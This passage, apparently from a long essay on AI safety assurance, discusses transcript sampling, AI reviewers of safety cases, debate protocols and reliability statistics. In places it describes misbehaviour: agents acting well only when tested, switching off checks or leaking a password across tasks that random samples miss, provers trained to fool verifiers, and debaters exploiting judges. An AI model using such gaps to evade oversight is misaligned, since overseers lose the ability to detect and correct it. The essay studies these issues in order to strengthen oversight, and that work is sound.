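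The laboratory can prevent some of this by storing all the transcripts where neither the team nor the agent can alter them, and only then letting the assessor draw random numbers. This stops anyone from tidying up the chosen transcripts, but it doesn't help if the agent behaved well in every test because it knew it was being tested. The FRC also lists "haphazard" selection, in which an auditor picks items without any system, but the assessor should use real random numbers because a tired reader may avoid the longest transcripts, where a complicated fault is probably more likely.

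### What no sample shows

An auditor cannot find a company's unrecorded debts by checking the recorded ones. The PCAOB advises auditors to sample from a source that would include the missing items. For example, they might check whether the company had recorded the purchases behind payments made after the year's end. The FRC also requires evidence that the population being sampled is complete. If the agent can run commands that never reach a transcript, it could misbehave without any of the million transcripts showing it. The assessor could start from the network logs or the bills for computing time, pick entries at random, and look for the transcript that explains each one.

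An argument can be wrong even when its evidence is sound. In one test that Mohl and colleagues examined, an agent had to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph. It read the labels in the code instead and never ran the programs. The answer was right and the transcript was genuine, but the success did not show that the agent could reproduce the result.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found a similar fault in a whole set of results. The standard agent supplied with one benchmark had some of the benchmark's test cases among its worked examples, which inflated its scores. The researchers noticed this only when they used software to analyse the logs after testing had finished.

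*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues from problems like these that scores show only what an agent achieved, so reviewers need logs to see how it did so. But a reviewer who samples logs just to confirm that each answer is correct will pass all of them. A larger sample will not reveal the fault unless the reviewer also asks whether a correct answer supports the claim.

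A random sample can miss faults that are visible only across transcripts. Suppose the agent copies a password into a comment during one task and uses it during another. Each transcript might look harmless alone. In a random sample of 3,000 from the million, the chance of drawing both is 0.003 × 0.003, or about nine in a million. Even a reviewer who drew both would have to remember the first when reading the second to notice the fault.

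This problem is worse for code, because a line means little without the lines it works with. If a fault depended on two distant lines, an assessor who read a random 1 percent of the laboratory's 300,000 lines would have a one in 10,000 chance of reading both. Sampling whole modules or whole changes would make each item understandable, but the assessor would still miss faults that arise between modules. A random sample of code is more useful for estimating how carefully the agent usually works than for showing that the pipeline is safe.

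### Proofs designed for spot checks

Spot checks are likely to miss a fault that sits in only one place. If a formal proof has a million steps and one is wrong, a reader who checks 3,000 random steps has a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. Computer scientists can avoid this problem by rewriting the proof as a probabilistically checkable proof, which has so much redundancy that if the claim is false, any attempt to prove it must contain errors in a large share of the places a checker might look.

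In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several colleagues showed that any formal proof can be rewritten, without becoming unmanageably long, so that a checker can test it in rounds, reading the same small number of symbols in each round however long the proof is. Each round catches a false claim at least half the time, so after 20 independent rounds the chance of missing it is less than one in a million.

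The rewriting uses polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point. In the same way, two different polynomials whose highest power is 999 agree at no more than 999 points. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. The author turns the proof into a list of numbers, say 1,000 of them, and finds the polynomial that passes through them all.
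2. The author writes down the polynomial's value at 100,000 points instead of 1,000. Changing even one of the original numbers would now change nearly the whole table.
3. The rules of logic become equations between polynomials. If any step breaks a rule, the two sides of an equation are different polynomials, so they agree at no more than a few percent of the points.
4. The checker picks a point at random and compares the two sides. A few more random readings test whether the table really comes from a polynomial.

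The author has to fix the whole table before the checker chooses any points, since otherwise the author could invent answers to fit. The laboratory needs the same precaution with its transcripts.

Cryptographers use related methods to let one computer prove to another that it ran a long program correctly. The laboratory could use them to show that its scoring program processed all million transcripts and produced the reported scores. An assessor could check this without rerunning the program, and could rule out a faked or interrupted run. But if the program ignores comments, where the agent leaves its notes, the scores will be misleading even though the proof is valid.

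The method needs a fully formal claim, because the author can turn a rule into an equation only if somebody has stated the rule exactly. "The program gave this transcript a score of 7" is exact enough. Claims about the agent's behaviour still lack a formal statement, so a bad transcript violates no equation, and its fault stays in one place, where a reader who checks only a sample may miss it. Some researchers hope that debate between AI systems could partly serve the same purpose for arguments in ordinary language, with one system pointing a human judge to the single step where the other went wrong.

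## AI systems as authors and reviewers of safety cases

AI systems could read the laboratory's 400 claims and million transcripts within days, and the assessor could then read only their reports. That would solve the problem of volume, but the assessor would need to know how many faults the AI systems miss.

### What engineers use language models for

Engineers have tried using language models to draft safety cases, find defeaters, review finished cases and explain them to people. Most drafting experiments start from a template, which is an argument from earlier successful cases with the details left blank. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a 38-element case by hand for the part of a self-driving system that predicts where other road users will go, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to re-create it from the same templates. INL's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled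 Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) explores a similar use for nuclear safety documents, partly to keep them up to date as the design changes.

*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that searched a company's files and drafted 70 cases to show that a wildfire monitoring system meets a European cybersecurity law. Of the 356 items of evidence in these cases, 307 (86 percent) cited a source in the files. Ikhwantri and colleagues describe this as a measure of traceability. A citation lets the assessor find the document, but the document may not support the claim.

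There is much less evidence on explanation. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) suggests that software could generate many versions of a case and keep the one easiest to follow. Bloomfield also found that discussing defeaters with a model helped his understanding. But a model can lose important details when it simplifies. Bloomfield had Google's Gemini Pro rewrite 285 real claims as short logical statements, and 36 (13 percent) lost or changed their meaning. In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities".

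### Experiments on finding faults

*CoDefeater* (Gohar et al., 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could find defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, in two safety cases, one for the machinery that protects the Large Hadron Collider and one for a drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that human analysts had listed and missed fewer than 15 percent. It also identified a real problem that the analysts had overlooked, which is that birds can attack the drone and drain its battery. It did worst on unstated assumptions. One collider claim relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal, and none of the model's defeaters covered the possibility that this was the wrong signal to monitor.

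*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, November 2025) reports on reviews of four whole safety cases by GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cases were small, with 24 to 76 elements each in Goal Structuring Notation. The models reviewed each case for whether a reader could follow the argument, whether its structure was correct, whether it was complete and unambiguous, and whether defeaters undermined it. With three prompt styles and five repetitions, there were 960 reviews in total.

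One of the researchers then scored every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5. The models averaged between 2.9 and 3.6 with only general instructions, and between 1.95 (DeepSeek-R1) and 2.5 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example. All four sometimes reported problems that did not exist and sometimes overlooked unsupported claims. In the case for a pump that gives patients painkillers, two different claims were labelled G3, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence when only one did.

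These scores do not measure reviewer sensitivity, because nobody had a list of the faults in the four cases. A review could be clear and useful about ten minor faults and still miss a serious one. When Yu and colleagues compared the models' own ratings of the cases, agreement was about the level expected by chance.

### Which objections still hold

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 14 works for NASA and concluded that none had shown language models to be effective at either task. Eight of the 14 described a test of effectiveness. Some tests consisted only of questions about notation, whose answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce small examples from academic papers, which it might have seen in training.

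Some of the criticism is out of date. Graydon and Lehman expected language models to copy patterns without grasping principles and to struggle with unusual cases. That is hard to maintain now that a model has proved the Riemann hypothesis. GPT-3.5's trouble with hidden assumptions is weak evidence about current models. So are the errors that Yu and colleagues recorded, since all four of their models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. A short conventional program could find the unsupported claims anyway.

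Using better models would not resolve the objections about method. A test on a 38-element example doesn't show what will happen with 400 claims and their evidence. Yu and colleagues' models had no access to the documents that the cases cited, so they wrongly reported some of those documents as problems, and a stronger model would lack the same information. Graydon and Lehman also want researchers to compare AI reviewers with cheaper aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters for people to use.

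Their most durable objection concerns the people who supervise the AI system. Checking an AI system's review is a different task from reviewing the case, and nobody has measured how well people do the checking. An assessor who receives a fluent review may skip the thinking that would have exposed its gaps.

There appears to be no published experiment in which a leading 2026 model reviews a full-size safety case with known faults. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) could provide a human benchmark. Six reviewers spent about four person-months in total on Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The argument assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike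 that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, although nobody had hidden anything. Researchers could test whether an AI reviewer raises the same objection to this case, but they would need a model that was not trained on the published review.

### Planted faults and expert judgement

The most direct way to measure an AI reviewer's sensitivity is to plant faults in a sound safety case. The laboratory could delete the words "in English" from the claim about scoring accuracy, attach the wrong test report to a claim, or remove a hazard from the list. If the reviewer finds 80 of 100 planted faults, its sensitivity to faults of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 percent. Unlike a person, an AI reviewer can repeat the test on hundreds of altered cases without getting tired or remembering the previous one.

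The laboratory also has to count false alarms. Suppose four of the 400 claims are faulty, and the reviewer flags 90 percent of faulty claims and 10 percent of sound ones. It will flag about 43 claims, of which only three or four are faulty. Someone has to dismiss the rest and, as Gohar and colleagues recommend, record why.

Planted faults test a reviewer only on the kinds of fault that whoever planted them thought of. If a language model writes them, it may produce only the kinds that a similar model can find.

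Another method is to mix the AI reviewer's defeaters with those from human experts, remove the names, and ask other experts to judge them all. This avoids prejudice for or against the machine, but the judges may be unreliable. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 AI-generated defeaters. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On whether the defeaters for a cruise control system gave a good reason for doubt, the experts agreed in 42 of 75 cases, no more often than chance would predict.

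Kappa understates agreement when nearly all ratings fall into two of the three categories, as they did here, but agreement in 56 percent of cases is still poor. Gohar and Lutz's assessors agreed much more closely (a kappa of 0.81) when they only had to decide whether a model's defeater matched one on an existing list. Matching is easier, but a model gets no credit for finding a real fault that the list omits, such as the birds.

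### Estimating the faults nobody found

Comparing two reviewers' lists of faults can give an estimate of how many both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They tag and release one catch, then count the tagged fish in a second.

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 faults in a safety case, reviewer B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. A found 24 of B's 30 faults, or 80 percent. If A finds 80 percent of faults in general, the 40 that A found are 80 percent of the total, so the total is 50. The general formula is:

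estimated total = (faults found by A × faults found by B) / faults found by both = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

| | Found by B | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| **Found by A** | 24 | 16 |
| **Missed by A** | 6 | 4 (estimated) |

The two reviewers found 46 different faults (40 + 30 − 24), so an estimated four remain. This assumes that the faults one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find.

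A shared error is a mistake that both reviewers miss because they have the same blind spot, and it makes the estimate too low. Suppose the case contains another 20 faults that neither reviewer can recognise. Their lists do not change, so the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 70 and 24 faults remain unfound. Obvious faults cause a milder version of the problem, because both reviewers find them and the overlap makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are.

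The estimate can also be too high. In Greenwell and colleagues' study, two people noted 15 and 18 fallacies in the European vertical separation case, with 4 in common. The formula gives a total of about 68, but one person had not marked every repeat of a fallacy, which reduced the overlap and raised the estimate.

Bloomfield tried the method on defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini Pro produced for the same project. He estimated about 70 defeaters from an overall list of 40, and about 30 when he used only the 20 most important. He called the exercise speculative. One difficulty was deciding when two defeaters were the same. One of ChatGPT's defeaters was that abstract models might hide real defects, while one of Gemini's was that a particular model left out timing and hardware failures. In the example above, stricter matching that cut the overlap from 24 to 20 would raise the estimate from 50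 to 60.

Bloomfield also warned that models trained on similar data are not independent. Neither model found the defeater he considered most important, although they did find its general class.

### What a second AI reviewer adds

Suppose the laboratory's assessor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the case contains a serious fault. If an AI reviewer that finds 80 percent of such faults and raises no false alarms reports nothing, the chance falls to about 17 percent. If a second, equally good reviewer with independent errors also reports nothing, it falls to about 4 percent. But if the second reviewer has exactly the same blind spots as the first, the chance stays at about 17 percent, however many more copies the laboratory runs.

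Disagreement between models does not show that their errors are independent. Yu and colleagues' four models gave the cases quite different scores, yet all overlooked some unsupported claims. The laboratory could measure shared errors better by planting faults and counting how many both reviewers miss. If each reviewer misses 20 of 100 faults and their errors are independent, both should miss about four of the same faults, so a count of 15 would be a clear sign that their errors are related.

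The author of a case and its reviewer can also share errors. Bloomfield tested his logical statements by having the model translate them back into ordinary English, which exposed many lost details. But if the model had misread "threat assessment" as a claim that the assessment was adequate, when the original meant only that someone had carried one out, the English version would have repeated the mistake and still matched the logical statement. So it is essential to compare the English with the original claim, as Bloomfield did.

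Using models from different companies probably helps, as does giving one reviewer the raw logs and another only the argument. Reviewers should also work separately before they confer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) studied panels of judges who discussed their answers. In panels that lacked diversity, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In diverse panels, they corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

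### How debate narrows what a person reads

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person judges only the branch of the argument they end up disputing. For the laboratory's case, it could work like this:

1. The defender divides the top claim into 20 smaller claims that together imply it.
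2. The challenger picks the one it considers false, or argues that the 20 do not imply the top claim.
3. The defender divides the disputed claim again, and the challenger picks again.
4. They continue until they disagree about something a person can check, such as one transcript or one permission setting.
5. The judge decides that point, and whoever is right about it wins the whole debate.

The judge might read 60 claims and one transcript. If only one of the million transcripts showed the agent switching off a check, a challenger that had read them all could point the judge to it, whereas a sample would almost certainly miss it.

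Chess illustrates the theory behind debate. To prove that White can force a win, one advocate would have to show a reply to every possible move by Black, and the full list would be far too long to read. But if two perfect players play a single game, a spectator who knows only the rules can see who wins. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with limited computing time can settle far harder problems by watching two perfect debaters than by checking one advocate's written proof. In complexity theory, the written proof covers the class NP and the debate covers PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger.

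Real debaters are not perfect, so later theorists looked for versions of debate that require less of them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises one version, doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation and a dishonest opponent gains nothing from having exponentially more.

These guarantees concern which side can win if it plays well. The judge must still decide the last point correctly, and training must produce debaters that play well. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that an honest debater could disclose information in the transcript that it should have kept private.

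### Obfuscated arguments and the prover-estimator version

The procedure above fails if the challenger knows that a conclusion is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. A dishonest defender could divide a false claim into 400 plausible pieces, one of which is false, so that neither side can tell which. The challenger will probably pick a true piece and lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Such arguments arose in an early experiment on debate without anyone designing them.

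*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the challenger's task. The prover still divides the claim into pieces, but its opponent, the estimator, only gives each piece a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a piece and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that piece.

The estimator can express well-founded doubt without finding the fault by rating each of the 400 pieces as 99.75 percent likely to be true. Each rating is reasonable, and the 0.25 percent doubts add up to 100 percent, so the ratings are consistent with the whole argument being false. The prover can't win by showing that one rating is too low, because it doesn't know which pieces are true either.

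The method works reliably for honest provers only if their argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. Without stability, an honest estimator can still refute a false argument, but a true one may also be rejected. A safety case that needs all 400 of its claims to be true is probably a poor candidate, because small doubts about the claims add up. It might need overlapping safeguards and evidence so that no single claim is essential.

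### Experiments with debate

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on technical topics that few of them knew well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Taking a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent.

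About half the participants had started with a mistaken belief about the topic, so debate corrected some errors. But 58 percent accuracy is not much better than guessing between two answers, and an assessor would need to do far better. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

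Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic problems with known answers. One model proposed a solution, a second criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with the weaker Gemini 3 Flash as judge. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

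The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the other two combinations, judges checked less once a critic was present and took its objections on trust. A single criticism brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. These results suggest that the laboratory could have one strong AI reviewer list its objections and a person test each one, which takes less work than a full debate.

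Neither experiment tested the feature of debate that matters most for a large safety case, which is that a person reads one branch of the argument and relies on the debaters for the rest. In Carro and colleagues' study, each side had only three turns of at most 100 words each, and in Elasky and colleagues' study, the judges could see the whole solution.

### Training models to be easier to check

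Developers can also train a model to write arguments that a less capable reader can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge solutions. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's.

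The second result points to a risk in pursuing clearer safety cases. Training to satisfy a reader can make true arguments easier to check, but it can also make false arguments more convincing. As Elasky and colleagues point out, this training rewards legible reasoning rather than true conclusions.

Later researchers have trained models through debate. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a weaker AI judge helped debaters improve at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another experiment, debate training reduced models' tendency to earn high scores without doing the task properly. Nobody seems to have trained a model specifically to write safety cases that people can check.

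### Who checks the checker

If an AI system reviews the laboratory's safety case, the executive needs a reason to trust the review. A second AI system could check the first, and a third could check the second, but each would need checking too. Adding levels helps only if each one is easier for people to examine than the one below. Proof checkers in mathematics meet this condition because their kernels are small enough for people to study, but no similar kernel exists for arguments about how an agent will behave.

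The most promising place for human checking to stop is probably the evidence about the AI reviewer. An assessor could read 200 planted faults in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each. The assessor would need to understand what the top claim means and which faults would matter, and judge whether the planted faults resemble them, but would not need to understand how the reviewer works. Someone must also know which documents the reviewer saw, whether it shares a developer or training data with the agent, and whether the agent could have influenced it. If the laboratory used the same model as agent and reviewer, a tendency to regard switching off a check as harmless could affect both the agent's behaviour and the review.

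This evidence is limited because people can plant only the faults they can think of. Bloomfield argues that searching for defeaters helps people understand a system, and worries that AI assistance may displace that effort. An assessor who stops searching will gradually lose the knowledge needed to invent good faults for testing the reviewer.

An AI reviewer might also report a serious fault that nobody at the laboratory can understand. The executive could reasonably delay approval until someone has investigated, because a false alarm would mostly waste time. Approving the agent because the reviewer found nothing is riskier, since a missed fault could pass into every later model.

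## Whether assurance needs understanding or only justified confidence

Qualified tools, proof checkers, samples and AI reviewers can all give the laboratory's executive reasons to believe that the agent is safe without explaining why it is safe. The colleague who favours approval thinks such reasons suffice if they are strong, but the executive thinks somebody must also understand the case. Philosophers have defended both positions, mostly with science and medicine in mind, and engineers have worked out how much a record without failures can show.

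### Relying on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think someone else does. This is how most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer. He also thought that insisting on thinking for oneself is often irrational, because a layperson who reads up on a subject will usually judge it less well than an expert.

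Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent a combined total of about 50 working years collecting the data, and one of the five groups that analysed it spent another 60 working years on about a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was calculated. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things "vicariously", perhaps without fully understanding them, or only the group as a whole knows them.

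This kind of reliance works in physics because the people who took the measurements are among the authors. A reason to trust an expert is not evidence for what the expert says, so a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, as Hardwig pointed out. The people who signed off the Nimrod safety case could each point to another organisation, but nobody in the chain had evidence that the work was finished.

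Hardwig also accepted that a layperson has no rational way to choose between experts who disagree, may refuse to defer to an expert with an interest in the answer, and cannot defer without knowing who the experts are. The laboratory's executive could face all three problems, since the safety team may want approval and few outsiders have experience with such agents. The team's experts also know the evidence that the agent behaves well, which is different from knowing why it does.

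Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, distinguish "direct grasp" of part of a case from "warranted deference". Someone with direct grasp can personally reconstruct, explain and defend that part. Under warranted deference, someone who cannot reconstruct it may still rely on it if they know what it contributes and can state defensible grounds for trusting the people who do understand it. This distinction narrows the dispute. The executive does not have to grasp all 400 claims directly, but under warranted deference somebody has to grasp each of them.

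### Relying on processes nobody can follow

Sometimes no expert has followed the whole process either. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every part of it that affects whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if no human could know all those parts. A weather simulation that performs trillions of calculations is essentially opaque even to the people who wrote it.

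Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reply that scientists may still believe the results. They build on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Their version, computational reliabilism, justifies belief in a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is:

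- **Verification and validation:** the program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements.
- **Robustness analysis:** models with different structures give the same result.
- **A history of successes and failures:** the techniques behind the simulation have a record.
- **Expert knowledge:** people who know the subject approve the assumptions and the range of plausible results.

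Durán and Formanek illustrate this with two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, while the other represented populations connected by travel. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were close, but their estimates of how many people would catch the disease differed by 5 to 10 percent. The researchers traced this difference to the second model's assumption that people mix evenly. They could learn this from the comparison without following every calculation. However, both models used the same starting conditions, so a mistake in those conditions could have made both results wrong.

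The approach is weaker where measurements are scarce. Durán and Formanek give the example of climate science, where researchers must rely more on expert knowledge because validation is difficult. They also warn against assuming that a method with a good record in one field will be reliable in another. Anyone who trusts a check must be able to give reasons for trusting it, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

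Durán has since extended computational reliabilism from simulations to algorithms more broadly, but the theory gives the laboratory's executive only limited help. Scientists who cannot follow a weather simulation still know the physics it approximates, so they can recognise an absurd result. The laboratory has no comparable theory of how its agent should behave in each situation, and a new model has only a short track record.

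### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

Medicine is probably the best example for the view that assurance needs only justified confidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. A well-run trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody can explain how.

Trials have also shown that some explanations led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials showed that the theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than those who did not.

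A system's good record can also mislead if people use the system for a different decision. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, which was correct in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could do without intensive care would have put those patients in danger.

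Someone who prefers accuracy to explanation can reply that hospitals should use a system only for the task they tested it on. This is a good rule, but to apply it, somebody has to recognise that predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding who needs care. More tests on the same kind of data would have confirmed that the predictions were accurate without revealing this difference.

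A drug is also easier to test than an AI agent. Its chemistry stays the same after approval, and it does not act differently because it is in a trial. Even so, a trial of a few thousand patients can miss a rare side effect that emerges only after many more people have taken the drug.

### Understanding as a grasp that people can use

The philosopher Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* (2017) defines understanding in a way that supports the executive's side, and Bloomfield applies her definition to safety cases. Roughly, to understand a subject is to hold a broad, connected body of information about it that rests on fact, responds to evidence, and lets a person draw new conclusions and act on them. Elgin calls this a grasp of the subject. An engineer who can work out how the winch's safe load changes when the ship rolls has a grasp of the winch, whereas a sailor who has only memorised its maximum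 load knows a fact about it.

The information does not all have to be true. Elgin uses "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that helps people understand because it leaves things out. The winch's engineer might treat the load as a steady weight, which is never quite true but is close enough in harbour. In a storm, the waves jerk the cable and the simplification leaves out the main danger, so understanding the calculation includes knowing when to stop using it.

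On similar grounds, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends explanations that only approximate how an AI system reaches its results. They can still improve users' working understanding of the system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

Elgin also requires an account to connect with the world through examples. A scrap of cloth in a tailor's catalogue shows a colour because it has that colour. Evidence works the same way, so twenty years of lifting in harbour is a sample of the winch's performance in harbour but not in a storm. The parts of the account should also support one another, and people should revise it when a new fact does not fit. This helps with the pneumonia ratings, because anyone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could see that the ratings needed explaining.

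Bloomfield argues that the purpose of a safety case is to demonstrate and communicate understanding. He generalises a principle of British nuclear regulation into the requirement that decision-makers understand the risks well enough to make valid decisions and accept responsibility for them. If he is right, a case that nobody understands has failed even if the system is safe. But the colleague could reply that organisations may now need safety cases for another purpose. Bloomfield describes his work as preliminary and reports no trial showing that better understanding leads to safer decisions.

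The breast cancer surgeons are a difficult case for his side because they had a coherent account of the disease, could explain it and acted on it, but it was wrong. Elgin could answer that the account had too little connection with the evidence, but the surgeons could not have learned that by checking its coherence. Bloomfield himself worries that a coherent account can make people slow to accept something new. He cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who warned that people first try to force an unprecedented event into familiar categories. Understanding needs tests to correct it, so the executive cannot reasonably ask for understanding instead of evidence.

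### How long a clean record has to be

The colleague's position is harder to defend when a disaster has to be extremely rare. For airliners, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that life at up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the rate must be no worse than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

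If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the rule of three applies to hours of operation as it does to transcripts. Engineers who want 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take one unit about 342,000 years, or a thousand units running day and night about 342 years. If one failure occurred, the engineers would have to start again or accept a much longer test.

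Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what engineers can infer from a failure-free record. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failure, they can estimate its chance of running another *m* hours without failure as *n*/(*n* + *m*). A billion failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years, would therefore give only a 50 percent chance of a billion more.

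Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, calculated how long testers would expect to wait for one failure. They used a stricter target of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. The wait would be about 1.14 million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once.

They also examined possible shortcuts, such as fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08 percent after they removed six. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

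Faster testing helps only if a system rarely has to act. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system that received one input a month would need 16 days of testing, but flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. Running several separately written programs lets them outvote a faulty one if they fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that no practical experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

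The laboratory's agent is more like the slow system, because many copies can work on test tasks at once. If all million transcripts were clean and the tasks perfectly represented the real pipeline, the chance of a serious failure would probably be no more than three in a million per task. If the agent did 10,000 tasks a year, the yearly chance could still be as high as 3 percent. Showing that it was no more than one in a million would take about 30 billion clean tests.

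Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability people can scientifically justify are relatively modest. A modest level is enough for many uses. If the worst the agent could do was waste an afternoon of computing time, the executive could accept a 3 percent yearly risk based on test results alone. The same risk would be hard to accept for a fault that passes into every later model.

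### Where the rest of the confidence comes from

Airliners meet their target although nobody has tested one for 342,000 years. Engineers also examine the design and construction, which can make them confident that there are few or no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that earlier confidence, called a prior, with test results.

Suppose engineers have confidence *c* that a system contains no dangerous faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without failing. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have passed the same test. The chance of another 10*n* hours without failure is:

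(*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*¹¹) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*)

The exponent is 11 because a faulty system would have to survive the original test and ten more periods of the same length. Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer.

| Confidence before the test that there are no faults | Lowest chance of another 10*n* hours without failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 28% |

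Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 9 percent for engineers who have no other information. Most of the confidence in the table existed before the test began.

Bloomfield and Rushby use this result to make certification practical. A new aircraft can enter service with evidence for only its first period of flying. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in a year, the engineers need 10,000 clean hours beforehand, which ten units can complete in about six weeks. Each year of safe flying then provides evidence for the next. Philip Koopman accepts this method only if it starts from justified prior confidence, and objects that the earliest passengers bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the risk is tolerable from the start.

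The method depends on the prior, so its answer is worthless if the 95 percent is unjustified. For conventional systems, Bloomfield and Rushby get the prior from people who understand the design in detail, but they consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. The prior could also come from a machine-checked proof, which could justify high confidence in code that nobody has read, as long as somebody has specified correctly what the code must do. A long record of similar systems might also provide a prior by showing how often engineers who use a certain method leave dangerous faults.

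The calculation therefore shows that tests of the finished system alone cannot justify confidence that failures are very rare. It does not prove that assurance always needs understanding. Neither alternative source of support helps much with the laboratory's agent, because nobody can fully specify good behaviour and the agent may differ from earlier models in unknown ways. The executive could ask for tight limits on the damage the agent can do, so that its safety case needs only a level of reliability that tests can support.

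### Four jobs for understanding

Barrett and colleagues list five abilities that show that someone understands a safety case: following its reasoning, explaining it, predicting how changes would affect it, challenging it, and revising it. People who rely on a case need these abilities mainly to notice a missing hazard, judge whether old evidence applies in a new setting, repair the case after a surprise, and take responsibility for the decision.

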